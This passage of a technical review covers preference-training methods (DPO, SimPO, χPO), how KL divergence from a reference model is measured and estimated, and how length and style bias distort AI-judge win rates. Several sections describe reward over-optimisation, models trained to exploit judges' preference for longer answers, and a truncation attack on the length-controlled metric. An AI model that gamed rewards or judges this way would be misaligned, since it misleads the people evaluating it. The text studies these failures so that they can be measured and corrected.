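The number format can also constrain training. In bfloat16, a compact format common in training, a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so an update of 0.000001 is rounded away unless the software keeps a more precise copy of the weight. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that this rounding explained why reinforcement learning appeared to change only a few of a model's weights. When they trained in a more precise format, many more weights changed but performance was the same, so the rounding did not matter for their results.

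Limiting how much the weights change constrains behaviour only loosely. In a small image-recognition experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues tried to predict how much of an earlier task a network would forget. The KL divergence from the starting model explained 96% of the variance, while measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%.

### On-policy sampling

A policy that trains on its own responses tends to stay near its starting point even without a penalty. Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two are correct. If training keeps the model's own correct answers and discards the rest, the probabilities become 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. The KL divergence from the start is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the model instead learns from a dataset that always gives the second answer, it is also always correct, but its probabilities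 become 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the divergence is $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a policy's own answers in this way gives the always-correct policy closest to the original in KL divergence. Under some regularity conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward also converges to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to answer science questions using four methods, all without a KL penalty. The two on-policy methods trained the model on its own answers, one using both correct and incorrect answers and the other only correct ones. The two offline methods were SFT, which uses only correct answers, and SimPO, which uses both. At the same accuracy, both on-policy methods ended much closer to the starting model than SFT and SimPO did. Learning from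 incorrect answers made little difference, so the gap seems to have come from whether the model trained on its own answers.

SimPO drifted in this experiment, but Meng and colleagues report low KL for it. Shenfeld and colleagues write the loss without length normalisation, which makes it the bare loss with a beta of 1 and a target margin of 1. The incorrect answers also came from a different model, and the training data covered one narrow subject. These differences are consistent with Meng and colleagues' explanation that the training recipe, including diverse data, keeps SimPO close to its starting model. The experiment did not vary them separately, so it cannot confirm that explanation.

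On-policy results don't show that offline training can do without a reference model, because offline training lacks this constraint. On-policy sampling isn't always enough. A right-or-wrong reward stops changing the policy once every answer is correct, but a learned reward model can keep giving higher scores to stranger text. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on its own samples, and it still ended up producing gibberish. Çağatan and Akgün saw over-optimisation in some online runs without a reference model, even at conservative learning rates.

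### Training past the usual stopping point

An experimenter can test for a hidden constraint directly by relaxing it. This means training with and without the reference term for several times the usual number of steps, at more than one learning rate, and measuring the quality of both policies throughout. Gao and colleagues did something close to this for the KL penalty in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues followed DPO past its peak, but only for one epoch and always with a reference model. Published comparisons between DPO and reference-free losses mostly report one checkpoint per run, which can't show what happens later in training.

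More recent work has not closed this gap. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still builds on these two studies, and points out that earlier research often took the reward model as given and did not examine how much divergence its preference data can support. If that amount differs between datasets, the number of training steps before a missing reference model matters will also differ.

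Long runs could also show in what sense preference training "needs" a reference model. If the reference-free policy peaks as high as DPO's but then declines much faster, the reference model isn't necessary for the best score, but it makes choosing when to stop easier. If the two curves stay together long after both peak, the reference term does little even when the schedule no longer protects the policy. If the reference-free policy has a lower peak than DPO's at every learning rate, early stopping can't replace the reference term.

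## How distance from the starting model is measured

Meng and colleagues report a low KL for SimPO, measured on the chosen responses of held-out preference pairs. The KL penalty in RLHF applies instead to responses the policy generates. A policy can be close to the reference model on the chosen responses but far from it on its own output, so a claim that KL stayed low without a reference model is hard to interpret without knowing which responses were used to measure it.

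### Whose responses

The RLHF objective uses the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's responses. It is large when the policy often produces responses that the reference model would almost never produce. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, averages $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over the reference model's responses. It is large when the policy almost never produces responses that the reference model often produces. *The Importance of Online Data* points out that the reverse KL requires fresh samples from the policy, while stored samples from the reference model are enough for the forward KL.

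Held-out chosen responses are not sampled from the trained model or the starting model, so a figure computed on them does not estimate the KL divergence between the two models in either direction. In the Mistral-Base setting, where Meng and colleagues ran their KL experiment, several other models wrote the responses, and the better ones were then chosen using preference labels.

An example with three possible responses shows how far apart the readings can be.

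| Response | Reference model | Trained policy | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.22 |
| B (rejected) | just under 0.5 | 0.01 | −3.91 |
| C (in no pair) | 0.000001 | 0.59 | +13.29 |

The policy has moved by 0.22 nats on the chosen response. The forward KL is 2.1 nats, nearly all of it from B. C adds almost nothing because the reference model produces it only once in a million samples. The reverse KL is 7.7 nats, and C's term alone is larger than that because the other terms sum to a negative number. Only the reverse KL reflects the policy's shift to producing mostly C.

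The DPO loss doesn't reflect the shift either. The policy margin between A and B has risen from about 0 to 3.7 nats, which looks like successful training. A policy that gives A 97.6% and B 2.4%, and leaves C at one in a million, has the same margin and therefore the same DPO loss at any beta, but its reverse KL is only 0.6 nats.

The example treats each response as a unit. For real text, one can also compute the KL between the two models' full next-token distributions at each position in a chosen response. This detects only some departures from the reference model. Suppose B and C open with the same word and A with a different one. The reference model gives the shared word a probability of 50% and the policy gives it 60%, so the KL at the start of A is 0.02 nats. The two models differ enormously after the shared word, but this method doesn't measure that difference because no chosen response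 begins with that word.

### What the data have to cover

*The Importance of Online Data* proves that DPO can end up in such a state even when it has learned the rewards almost perfectly on the data. The proof also uses three responses, and the reference model gives only the first two a nonzero probability. Suppose the reward implied by the policy is too low by the same small amount on both of these. Their ranking is then correct, but both have slightly less probability than they should, so the third response gets the remainder. Because the reference model never produces that response, the reverse KL is infinite.

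The remaining probability can be substantial. With a beta of 0.1, a reward error of 0.01 on both covered responses multiplies their probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, which frees almost 10% of the total probability for other responses. A real language model gives every text some probability, so its KL is finite but can still be very large.

Global coverage means that no policy under consideration makes any response more than $C$ times as probable as the reference model does. Under this condition, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is guaranteed to be at most proportional to $C$ times the root-mean-square error of the implied reward. The simplest way to ensure global coverage is for the reference model to give every possible text a probability of at least $1/C$. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, $C$ would then need more than 450 digits. DPO can do well in practice only because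 a language model generalises from the responses in the data to others.

RLHF needs less. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

The reference model has a penalty of zero, so the optimal policy's penalty can't exceed the reward it gains over the reference model, which is at most $2R$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this limits the KL divergence to $2R/\beta = 20$ nats. The argument works only because the penalty applies to whatever the policy generates.

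To test the idea, the paper adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples, which need no preference labels. It calls this method HyPO, which is unrelated to the Hybrid-DPO loss with the clipped reference margin. The experiment trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, with three random seeds per arm.

| Model | Loss | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
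|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO with KL penalty on samples | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO with KL penalty on samples | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The DPO runs had a reference model in the loss and trained only a low-rank adapter, yet the policies moved 45 and 69 nats from the starting model in a single epoch. So a reference term in an offline loss is not evidence that the policy stayed close. The gain in win rate is clearer for the larger model, because the smaller model's win rates had standard deviations of about 2.5 points. The experiment had no reference-free runs, so it can't show whether SimPO would have moved the policies further.

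### A stricter divergence

Even the reverse KL can be lenient about rare but extreme changes. If 1% of a policy's output consists of responses that have become $e^{100}$ times as probable, they add only 1 nat. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is for this reason too weak to prevent over-optimisation, and propose the chi-squared divergence:

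$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. In the three-response example, the reverse KL is 7.7 and the chi-squared divergence is about 174,000. With a beta of 0.1, the KL penalty would be 0.77 units of reward, which a mistaken reward model could easily outweigh. The chi-squared penalty would be about 17,400 units.

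Huang and colleagues prove that when a reward model is trained on the reference model's responses, its average error on another policy's responses is at most about $\sqrt{1 + D_{\chi^2}}$ times its average error on the reference model's, where $D_{\chi^2}$ is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. This divergence is chosen because the penalty then grows with the uncertainty about the reward.

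χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. This corresponds to adding the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and beta is 0.1, the best policy under KL alone can make a response up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as it is under the reference model. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

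Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a constructed case in which the reference model gives one decent response a probability of 50%, two rare responses 5% each, and a poor one 40%. The rare responses never appear in the data, and the fitted reward wrongly rates one of them highest. With a beta of 0.1, the DPO formula gives this overrated response 94% and the decent response 6%. The χPO formula gives the overrated response about 26% and the decent response 72%.

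The χPO loss still uses only the labelled pairs. In the three-response example, it is lower for the policy that kept its probability on A than for the one that moved it to C, whereas the DPO loss is the same for both. This advantage shrinks as $z$ gets smaller. If the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair have fallen by 20 nats, $z$ is about two billionths for each, and the loss is practically the DPO loss. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the implied rewards are bounded for every response, labelled or not, which excludes policies that moved their probability to a response like C. The clipping in the loss enforces such a bound only on the labelled pairs.

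Huang and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries, with three seeds per setting and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Beta | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting, a beta of 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO perform equally well within the error. χPO does better with longer training or a smaller beta. Using the same beta for both favours χPO, because a given beta penalises distance from the starting model more strongly in χPO than in DPO. Both methods also used the same learning rate.

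Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce the χPO results. Their experiments used the same summarisation task and model family. They also failed to reproduce published DPO baselines on a different dataset, so the problem may be in their setup. For now, the argument that KL is a lenient measure rests on the mathematics, and nobody has independently confirmed that the chi-squared version trains better models.

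### When the chosen response becomes less probable

Preference training often makes both responses in a pair less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the drop in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" and reports that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning. As a result, training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it less likely to refuse them.

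A small model shows how this happens. Three responses lie on a line at positions $x = 0$, 1 and 2, and the policy gives each a probability proportional to $e^{wx}$. At $w = 0$, each has 33%. In the only preference pair, position 1 is preferred to position 0, so training raises $w$. At $w = 2$, the probabilities are 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, with a margin of 2 nats, but the chosen response has lost almost two thirds of its probability to position 2, which nobody rated.

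Whether it is good to make an unrated response more probable depends on the quality of that response. *The Importance of Online Data* tested a similar linear model with 100 responses, only 50 of which appeared in the data. The chosen responses became less probable while the best response, which was not in the data, became more probable, so the policy extrapolated correctly. In a second test, the responses shared no features that the policy could generalise from, and DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality.

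Displacement is most likely when the two responses in a pair are similar. *Unintentional Unalignment* measures this similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which is computed from the model's internal representations of the two responses. Removing the pairs with the highest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the loss of refusals.

When displacement makes the chosen responses less probable than under the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those responses turns negative, even though a true KL divergence can't be negative. Reversing the sign makes the figure positive, but it still doesn't show whether the probability moved to good paraphrases of the chosen responses or to nonsense.

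Measuring distance on the chosen responses can also distort comparisons between losses. Adding a supervised term or a target margin to a loss changes the probability that the trained model assigns to those responses. Two models trained with different losses can therefore differ in measured distance even if their own outputs are equally far from the reference model's.

### Estimating KL from samples

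The reverse KL of a language model is always estimated from samples of the policy. For a sampled response $y$, let $\rho = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Three common estimators are usually called k1, k2 and k3. The table shows each estimator's mean and, in brackets, the standard deviation of a single sample. In the small shift, two responses each have a probability of 50% under the reference model, and 55% and 45% under the policy.

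| Estimator | Formula | Small shift (true KL 0.0050) | Three-response example (true KL 7.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $\rho$ | 0.0050 (0.0998) | 7.7 (6.7) |
| k2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2$ | 0.0050 (0.0005) | 52.2 (43.3) |
| k3 | $e^{-\rho} - 1 + \rho$ | 0.0050 (0.0007) | 7.7 (7.1) |

The plain log-ratio, k1, is unbiased, but for a small shift its noise is 20 times the quantity it estimates, and single values are often negative. k2 has little noise when the policy is close to the starting model, but a large bias when it is far away. k3 is never negative, and it is unbiased because $e^{-\rho}$ averages to 1 over the policy's samples. However, k3 can be huge for a response that the policy has become much less likely to produce than the starting model. Such responses are rarely sampled, but one with $\rho = -20$ has a k3 value of 485 million. Whole responses can reach such extreme log-ratios more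 easily than single tokens, so k3 is safer on single tokens.

One can reduce the noise further by using the full next-token distributions. The reverse KL of a whole response splits exactly into

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

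where $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. The policy must have written that text. With chosen responses in its place, the same sum is the token-by-token reading that missed C.

No estimator can correct for responses missing from the sample. If 1% of a policy's responses are gibberish with a log-ratio of 200, they add 2 nats to the KL, but 37% of 100-response samples will contain none of them.

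During training, the gradient of the estimate matters more than its value, and an estimate can have the right value but the wrong gradient. If the code adds k1 to the loss and differentiates it on sampled responses, the gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which averages to zero over the policy's samples because probabilities sum to one. The penalty therefore has no effect on average, even though the logged KL looks right. Differentiating k3 in the same way gives, on average, the gradient of the forward KL. In the three-response example, this pushes C down less than a fifth as strongly as the reverse KL would. Differentiating k2 gives the correct reverse-KL gradient, even though its value is biased.

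If the arm with a penalty differentiates k1, both arms train without an effective penalty, and their equal scores could be mistaken for proof that the reference model is unnecessary. Çağatan and Akgün avoid this by subtracting $\beta\rho$ from the reward, so that reinforcement learning treats it like any other part of the reward. The algorithm in *The Importance of Online Data* multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ by $\rho$ and holds $\rho$ constant. Both methods give the reverse-KL gradient.

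### Summed and per-token figures

The KL of a response is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to have a higher KL. The larger Pythia model's 69 nats come from summaries of at most 53 tokens, or at least 1.3 nats per token. The same total over a 500-token chat answer would be 0.14 nats per token, a much milder change. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats for 24 tokens is 0.33 nats per token.

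Removing the reference model can lengthen answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, answers trained without one were about twice as long as DPO's. If both policies had diverged equally per token, the summed KL would be about twice as high without the reference model. Per-token KL can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a policy diverges by 0.2 nats per token over 100 tokens, then adds 100 tokens of stock phrases to which it and the starting model assign equal probability. The sum remains 20 nats, but the per-token KL drops from 0.2 to 0.1.

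KL per token also depends on the order of averaging. If a 10-token response has a log-ratio of 10 nats and a 190-token response has a log-ratio of zero, averaging the two per-token rates gives 0.5 nats per token, while dividing the total by all 200 tokens gives 0.05. A paper that reports "KL per token" should therefore also give the summed KL and the response lengths.

Even when KL is measured well, the same value can accompany different outcomes in different models. In Çağatan and Akgün's online runs with an entropy bonus and no reference model, the KL of Pythia 1B grew steadily without an immediate collapse, while Pythia 2.8B over-optimised severely at similar values. They also measured the KL between successive policies during training, which stayed bounded in the runs with a KL penalty and kept growing in the runs without one, including some that looked healthy early on. These were single-seed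 runs, but measuring the KL between successive policies takes little extra work and may reveal problems earlier than measuring the distance from the starting model.

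## Length bias in AI judges

Training without a reference model can lengthen a policy's answers, which affects both its KL divergence and its benchmark scores. Most of the win rates in the dispute over reference models come from AI judges, which tend to prefer longer answers. Removing the reference model can therefore raise a policy's win rate without improving its answers.

### The benchmarks and their judges

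AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into an early chat demo. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate, so a model that equals the baseline scores 50%.

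Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the judge's preference for length by changing only the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The benchmark's designers had originally left length uncorrected because human raters showed a similar preference in their data. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the preference by training models to write longer answers.

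Arena-Hard also uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but has 500 technical queries and an older GPT-4 as the baseline. The judge writes its own answer first, then compares the two models' answers on a five-point scale, once in each order. Meng and colleagues report Arena-Hard win rates without correcting for length.

MT-Bench has only 80 questions. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline, and the ratings barely separate the methods. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, for example, DPO and SimPO both score 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. When Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation from SimPO on Mistral-Base, the answers became longer and more repetitive. GPT-4 Turbo's rating fell from 6.0 to 5.5, but the older GPT-4's rating stayed at 7.3. The choice of judge can therefore affect whether MT-Bench scores reflect such damage.

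### Why the reference term affects length

Small changes in the probability of the end-of-sequence token can have a large effect on length. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of stopping after each paragraph, so it writes two paragraphs on average. If training lowers the token's log-probability by 1 nat, the chance of stopping falls to 18% and the average rises to 5.4 paragraphs.

Liu and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of individual tokens before and after they trained their Mistral model with DPO. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token lost the most probability on average. It lost more when beta was smaller, and smaller betas generally led to longer answers. Weakening the reference term therefore lengthens answers even when the experimenter doesn't remove it.

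*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found the same dependence on beta in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on dialogues and on summaries. Chosen responses in the data were only 5% to 8% longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. DPO amplified this difference, and the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

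The rank correlation between length and average log-probability measures how strongly each trained model favours long text. It was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues also found that the model trained without normalisation tended to give the rejected response the higher reward when the chosen one was shorter. Training had apparently raised the probability of long responses so much that length outweighed the preference label.

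These correlations come from existing responses and don't predict how much a model writes. SimPO has a lower correlation than DPO, but its answers on AlpacaEval 2 are longer than DPO's in three of Meng and colleagues' four settings. An experimenter has to measure the length of the generated answers directly.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues' correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It begins with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt $x$:

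$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \sigma\left(a + b\,\tanh\left(\frac{n_{\text{model}} - n_{\text{base}}}{s}\right) + c\,d_x\right)$$

The model term $a$ measures how good the model's answers generally are compared with the baseline's. In the length term, $n_{\text{model}}$ and $n_{\text{base}}$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference across prompts. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from becoming longer still. The prompt term accounts for the baseline being better at some prompts than at others. In this term, $d_x$ describes the prompt's difficulty, and $c$ is how much that difficulty matters for this model.

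Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties $d_x$ once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately for each model, so that adding a new model leaves the old scores unchanged. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, compute the probability for every prompt and average the results.

Suppose a model has $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, and the standard deviation $s$ over all prompts is 500 characters. The table shows two of its prompts.

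| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length of the model's answer | 500 characters | 1,000 characters | |
| Model term | −1 | −1 | |
| Length term | 0.76 | 0.96 | |
| Prompt term | 0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Predicted win rate | 56.5% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Win rate with the length term at zero | 37.8% | 18.2% | 28.0% |

The model looks almost as good as the baseline in the raw figures, but the regression attributes about 19 of the 46.7 points to length.

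The length correction has effects of this size on the real leaderboard. In March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO, submitting the best of 16 sampled answers to each prompt, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The Mistral model's answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4's. After the correction, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

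Dubois and colleagues compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). A correlation of 0.98 corresponds to a typical error of about two places in the ranking. The models also varied widely in quality, so the correlation gives little evidence about whether the score can order two policies that differ only in their training loss.

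### What the correction can miss

The correction reduced the relative spread of win rates across the three prompts in the verbosity test (concise, standard and detailed) from about 25% to 10%. The results are more mixed in absolute terms.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Change | Length-controlled, concise to detailed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 to 51.6 | 9.7 |
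| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 to 23.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 to 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 to 33.8 | 12.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 to 22.0 | 6.2 |

For four of these five models, a single sentence in the prompt still moves the corrected score by 6 to 12 points. Most published gaps between DPO and reference-free losses are smaller than that. Part of the remaining change could be legitimate, since detailed answers may be better, but the test can't separate that part from leftover bias.

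Removing the reference model changes the length of the answers, which in turn changes the judge's verdict, so length is what statisticians call a mediator. Holding a mediator fixed removes every effect that passes through it. The corrected score therefore doesn't reflect whether the longer answers contain steps that users need or waste their time. The length-controlled win rate is the right measure of how the policies would compare at equal length, but a developer who must choose between them as they are also needs to know how the extra length affects users.

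The regression can also wrongly attribute the losses of bad answers to their length. Dubois and colleagues showed this with an attack in which they cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because the bad answers were also the short ones, the regression corrected for their length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on $b$ for this reason, which reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

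A reference-free policy could produce the reverse of this case by accident. Suppose its answers are good at normal length but long and rambling on some prompts, where they lose. The fitted $b$ is then negative. With $a = -1$ and $b = -1$, an answer one standard deviation too long has a predicted win rate of 15%, and setting the length term to zero raises it to 27%. The corrected score would credit the policy for concise answers it didn't write.

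The correction also fails when the policy's answers are much longer than the baseline's on every prompt. If they are all about four standard deviations longer, $\tanh$ is close to 1 for each of them and the length term is practically a constant. The regression can't distinguish a constant from the model term, and the penalty on $b$ makes it attribute most of the effect to the model, so the corrected win rate still includes most of the gain from length. Because $b$ is fitted separately for each model, the two arms of an ablation can also receive corrections of different strength, so it is worth publishing raw win rates and lengths next to the corrected figures.

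### Style, errors and self-preference

Length is only one of the things that sway an AI judge. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered the answers of a Llama 3 8B model trained by DPO and had GPT-4o mini judge them again on Arena-Hard. Having a model compress the answers as much as possible, without changing or removing factual claims, lowered the score by 63%. Making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%. Making one important fact in each answer wrong lowered it by only 13%.

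They also had four judges rate answers for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and give an overall verdict. Across models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. The style correlation is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the same judge gave all the scores and a good overall impression may have raised several of them together. The altered answers are better evidence because each change targeted one property. Feuer and colleagues studied only Arena-Hard and caution against assuming that other benchmarks behave the same way.

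A style bias matters for reference ablations if the two losses teach different styles. Meng and colleagues show a question that the DPO model answered with a flat numbered list and the SimPO model answered with points grouped under headings. One hand-picked pair doesn't establish a pattern, but the length correction wouldn't remove any advantage from such formatting. Dubois and colleagues suggest that one could add other features, such as the presence of lists, to the regression in the same way as length.

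Judges may also prefer their own answers. With GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline throughout, Mistral Large had a win rate of 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 45.5% when it judged itself. Part of this increase is general leniency, because as a judge Mistral Large also raised Claude 3 Opus from 40.4% to 47.5% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 19.3% to 28.9%. All three judges ranked the five models in this test in the same order.

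In a reference ablation, neither policy is the judge's own model, so a judge's preference for its own outputs should affect both arms about equally. The training data are a more likely confound. Most of these policies trained on UltraFeedback pairs scored by GPT-4, and the closely related GPT-4 Turbo then judges the results. A loss that lets the policy follow the labels more closely may therefore score higher by matching GPT-4 models' preferences. This would favour removing or weakening the reference term, though none of the experiments described here measures the effect.

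### Which way the bias pushes in the published ablations

Liu and colleagues compared DPO with the bare reference-free loss, which produced a model whose answers were twice as long. A judge not corrected for length would favour those longer answers, but DPO's reported 3.4-point lead is corrected for length. If the correction was too weak, or if it rewarded the bare loss for rambling answers, the true benefit of the reference model is larger than 3.4 points. If the extra length was useful to readers, the benefit is smaller. The same reasoning applies to their beta sweep, where an uncorrected judge would favour low betas.

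SimPO's answers are usually longer than DPO's too, but the difference is smaller. The table shows SimPO's lead over DPO in points and how much longer its answers were.

| Setting | Extra length, AlpacaEval 2 | Raw lead | Length-controlled lead | Extra length, Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 26% | 8.3 | 6.4 | 11% | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 21% | 9.9 | 5.3 | 4% | 4.7 |
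| Llama-3-Base | 13% | 4.8 | 3.8 | 25% | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | −3% | 2.6 | 4.4 | −5% | 1.2 |

On AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length shrinks SimPO's lead by 1 to 4.6 points in the three settings where it writes longer answers. Arena-Hard scores have no such correction here, and SimPO's lead consistently increases with the length difference. The largest published lead, 7.5 points, comes from the setting where SimPO's answers were 25% longer. Four settings are too few to prove that length caused the leads, but it would be unwise to treat the 7.5 points as a pure gain in quality.

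Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO exploits length very little because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. In their own results, however, the length-controlled rate is lower on Mistral-Instruct (32.1% against 34.8%). A higher length-controlled rate also mainly indicates that SimPO's answers are shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, while an ablation needs to check whether they are longer than DPO's.

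Correcting for length can also create a lead. Meng and colleagues later retrained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with preference labels from a better reward model. DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, but SimPO's answers were 11% shorter. Its length-controlled win rate was therefore higher, at 53.7% compared with 48.2% for DPO. Someone who thinks the correction is too strong would call this result a tie.

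The clearest reversal is CPO's on Mistral-Instruct, where it beat DPO by 3.9 points on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate but lost by 3.0 on the length-controlled one. Its answers were 79% longer than DPO's. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 22.6%, ahead of DPO's 16.3% and SimPO's 21.0%, though its confidence interval overlaps SimPO's. Its answers there were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's lack of a length penalty explains CPO's occasional wins over SimPO on that benchmark. On Mistral-Base, ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 answers were as long as DPO's, so length bias can't explain its small deficit there. On Arena-Hard, ORPO lost to DPO even though its answers were 22% longer.

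In the four cleanest comparisons, both losses have the same addition and only the reference margin changes. The table shows how removing the reference margin changes each score, in points.

| Setting | Addition in both losses | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | Length normalisation | −4.2 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-Base | Target margin | −3.3 | +1.1 | −0.9 |
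| Mistral-Instruct | Length normalisation | +9.2 | +13.3 | +4.9 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Target margin | −3.9 | −4.9 | +1.6 |

In both rows with a target margin, at least one uncorrected score has the opposite sign from the length-controlled one. These are also the rows in which neither loss normalises by length, so only the reference term limits length. Changes of about one point may be noise, but their contrast with drops of 3 to 4 points is harder to explain that way. An experimenter who looked only at raw win rates on Mistral-Base, or only at Arena-Hard on Mistral-Instruct, would have missed the drop in the length-controlled score.

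Hybrid-DPO with the SFT model as its reference beat SimPO only on raw win rates, which suggests that length bias favours the method with a reference model here. In the equally tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the reference-free losses led by about 2 points on Arena-Hard, and a modest difference in length could account for that lead.

### Other ways to handle length

An experimenter could match answers by length before judging by sampling several per prompt from each policy, then comparing the pair, one answer from each, that is closest in length. With eight samples, this takes eight times as much generation. It also works badly when one policy writes twice as much as the other, because the few answers that match are unusual for both. Still, it is better than cutting answers off at a fixed length, which would break the longer ones mid-sentence, or asking both models to be brief,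 which tests how well they follow that request.

A length-balanced win rate avoids the extra sampling. It averages the results separately for prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and for prompts where it is shorter, then weights the two averages equally. If a policy writes the longer answer on 95% of the 805 prompts, half of its score depends on the other 40 or so. In Dubois and colleagues' tests, this metric was by far the easiest to inflate by truncating answers.

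Length can also be controlled during training. Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha$ times the response's length from the reward and repeat the derivation of DPO, which adds one term to the logit:

$$\text{logit} = \beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \alpha\,(n_w - n_l)$$

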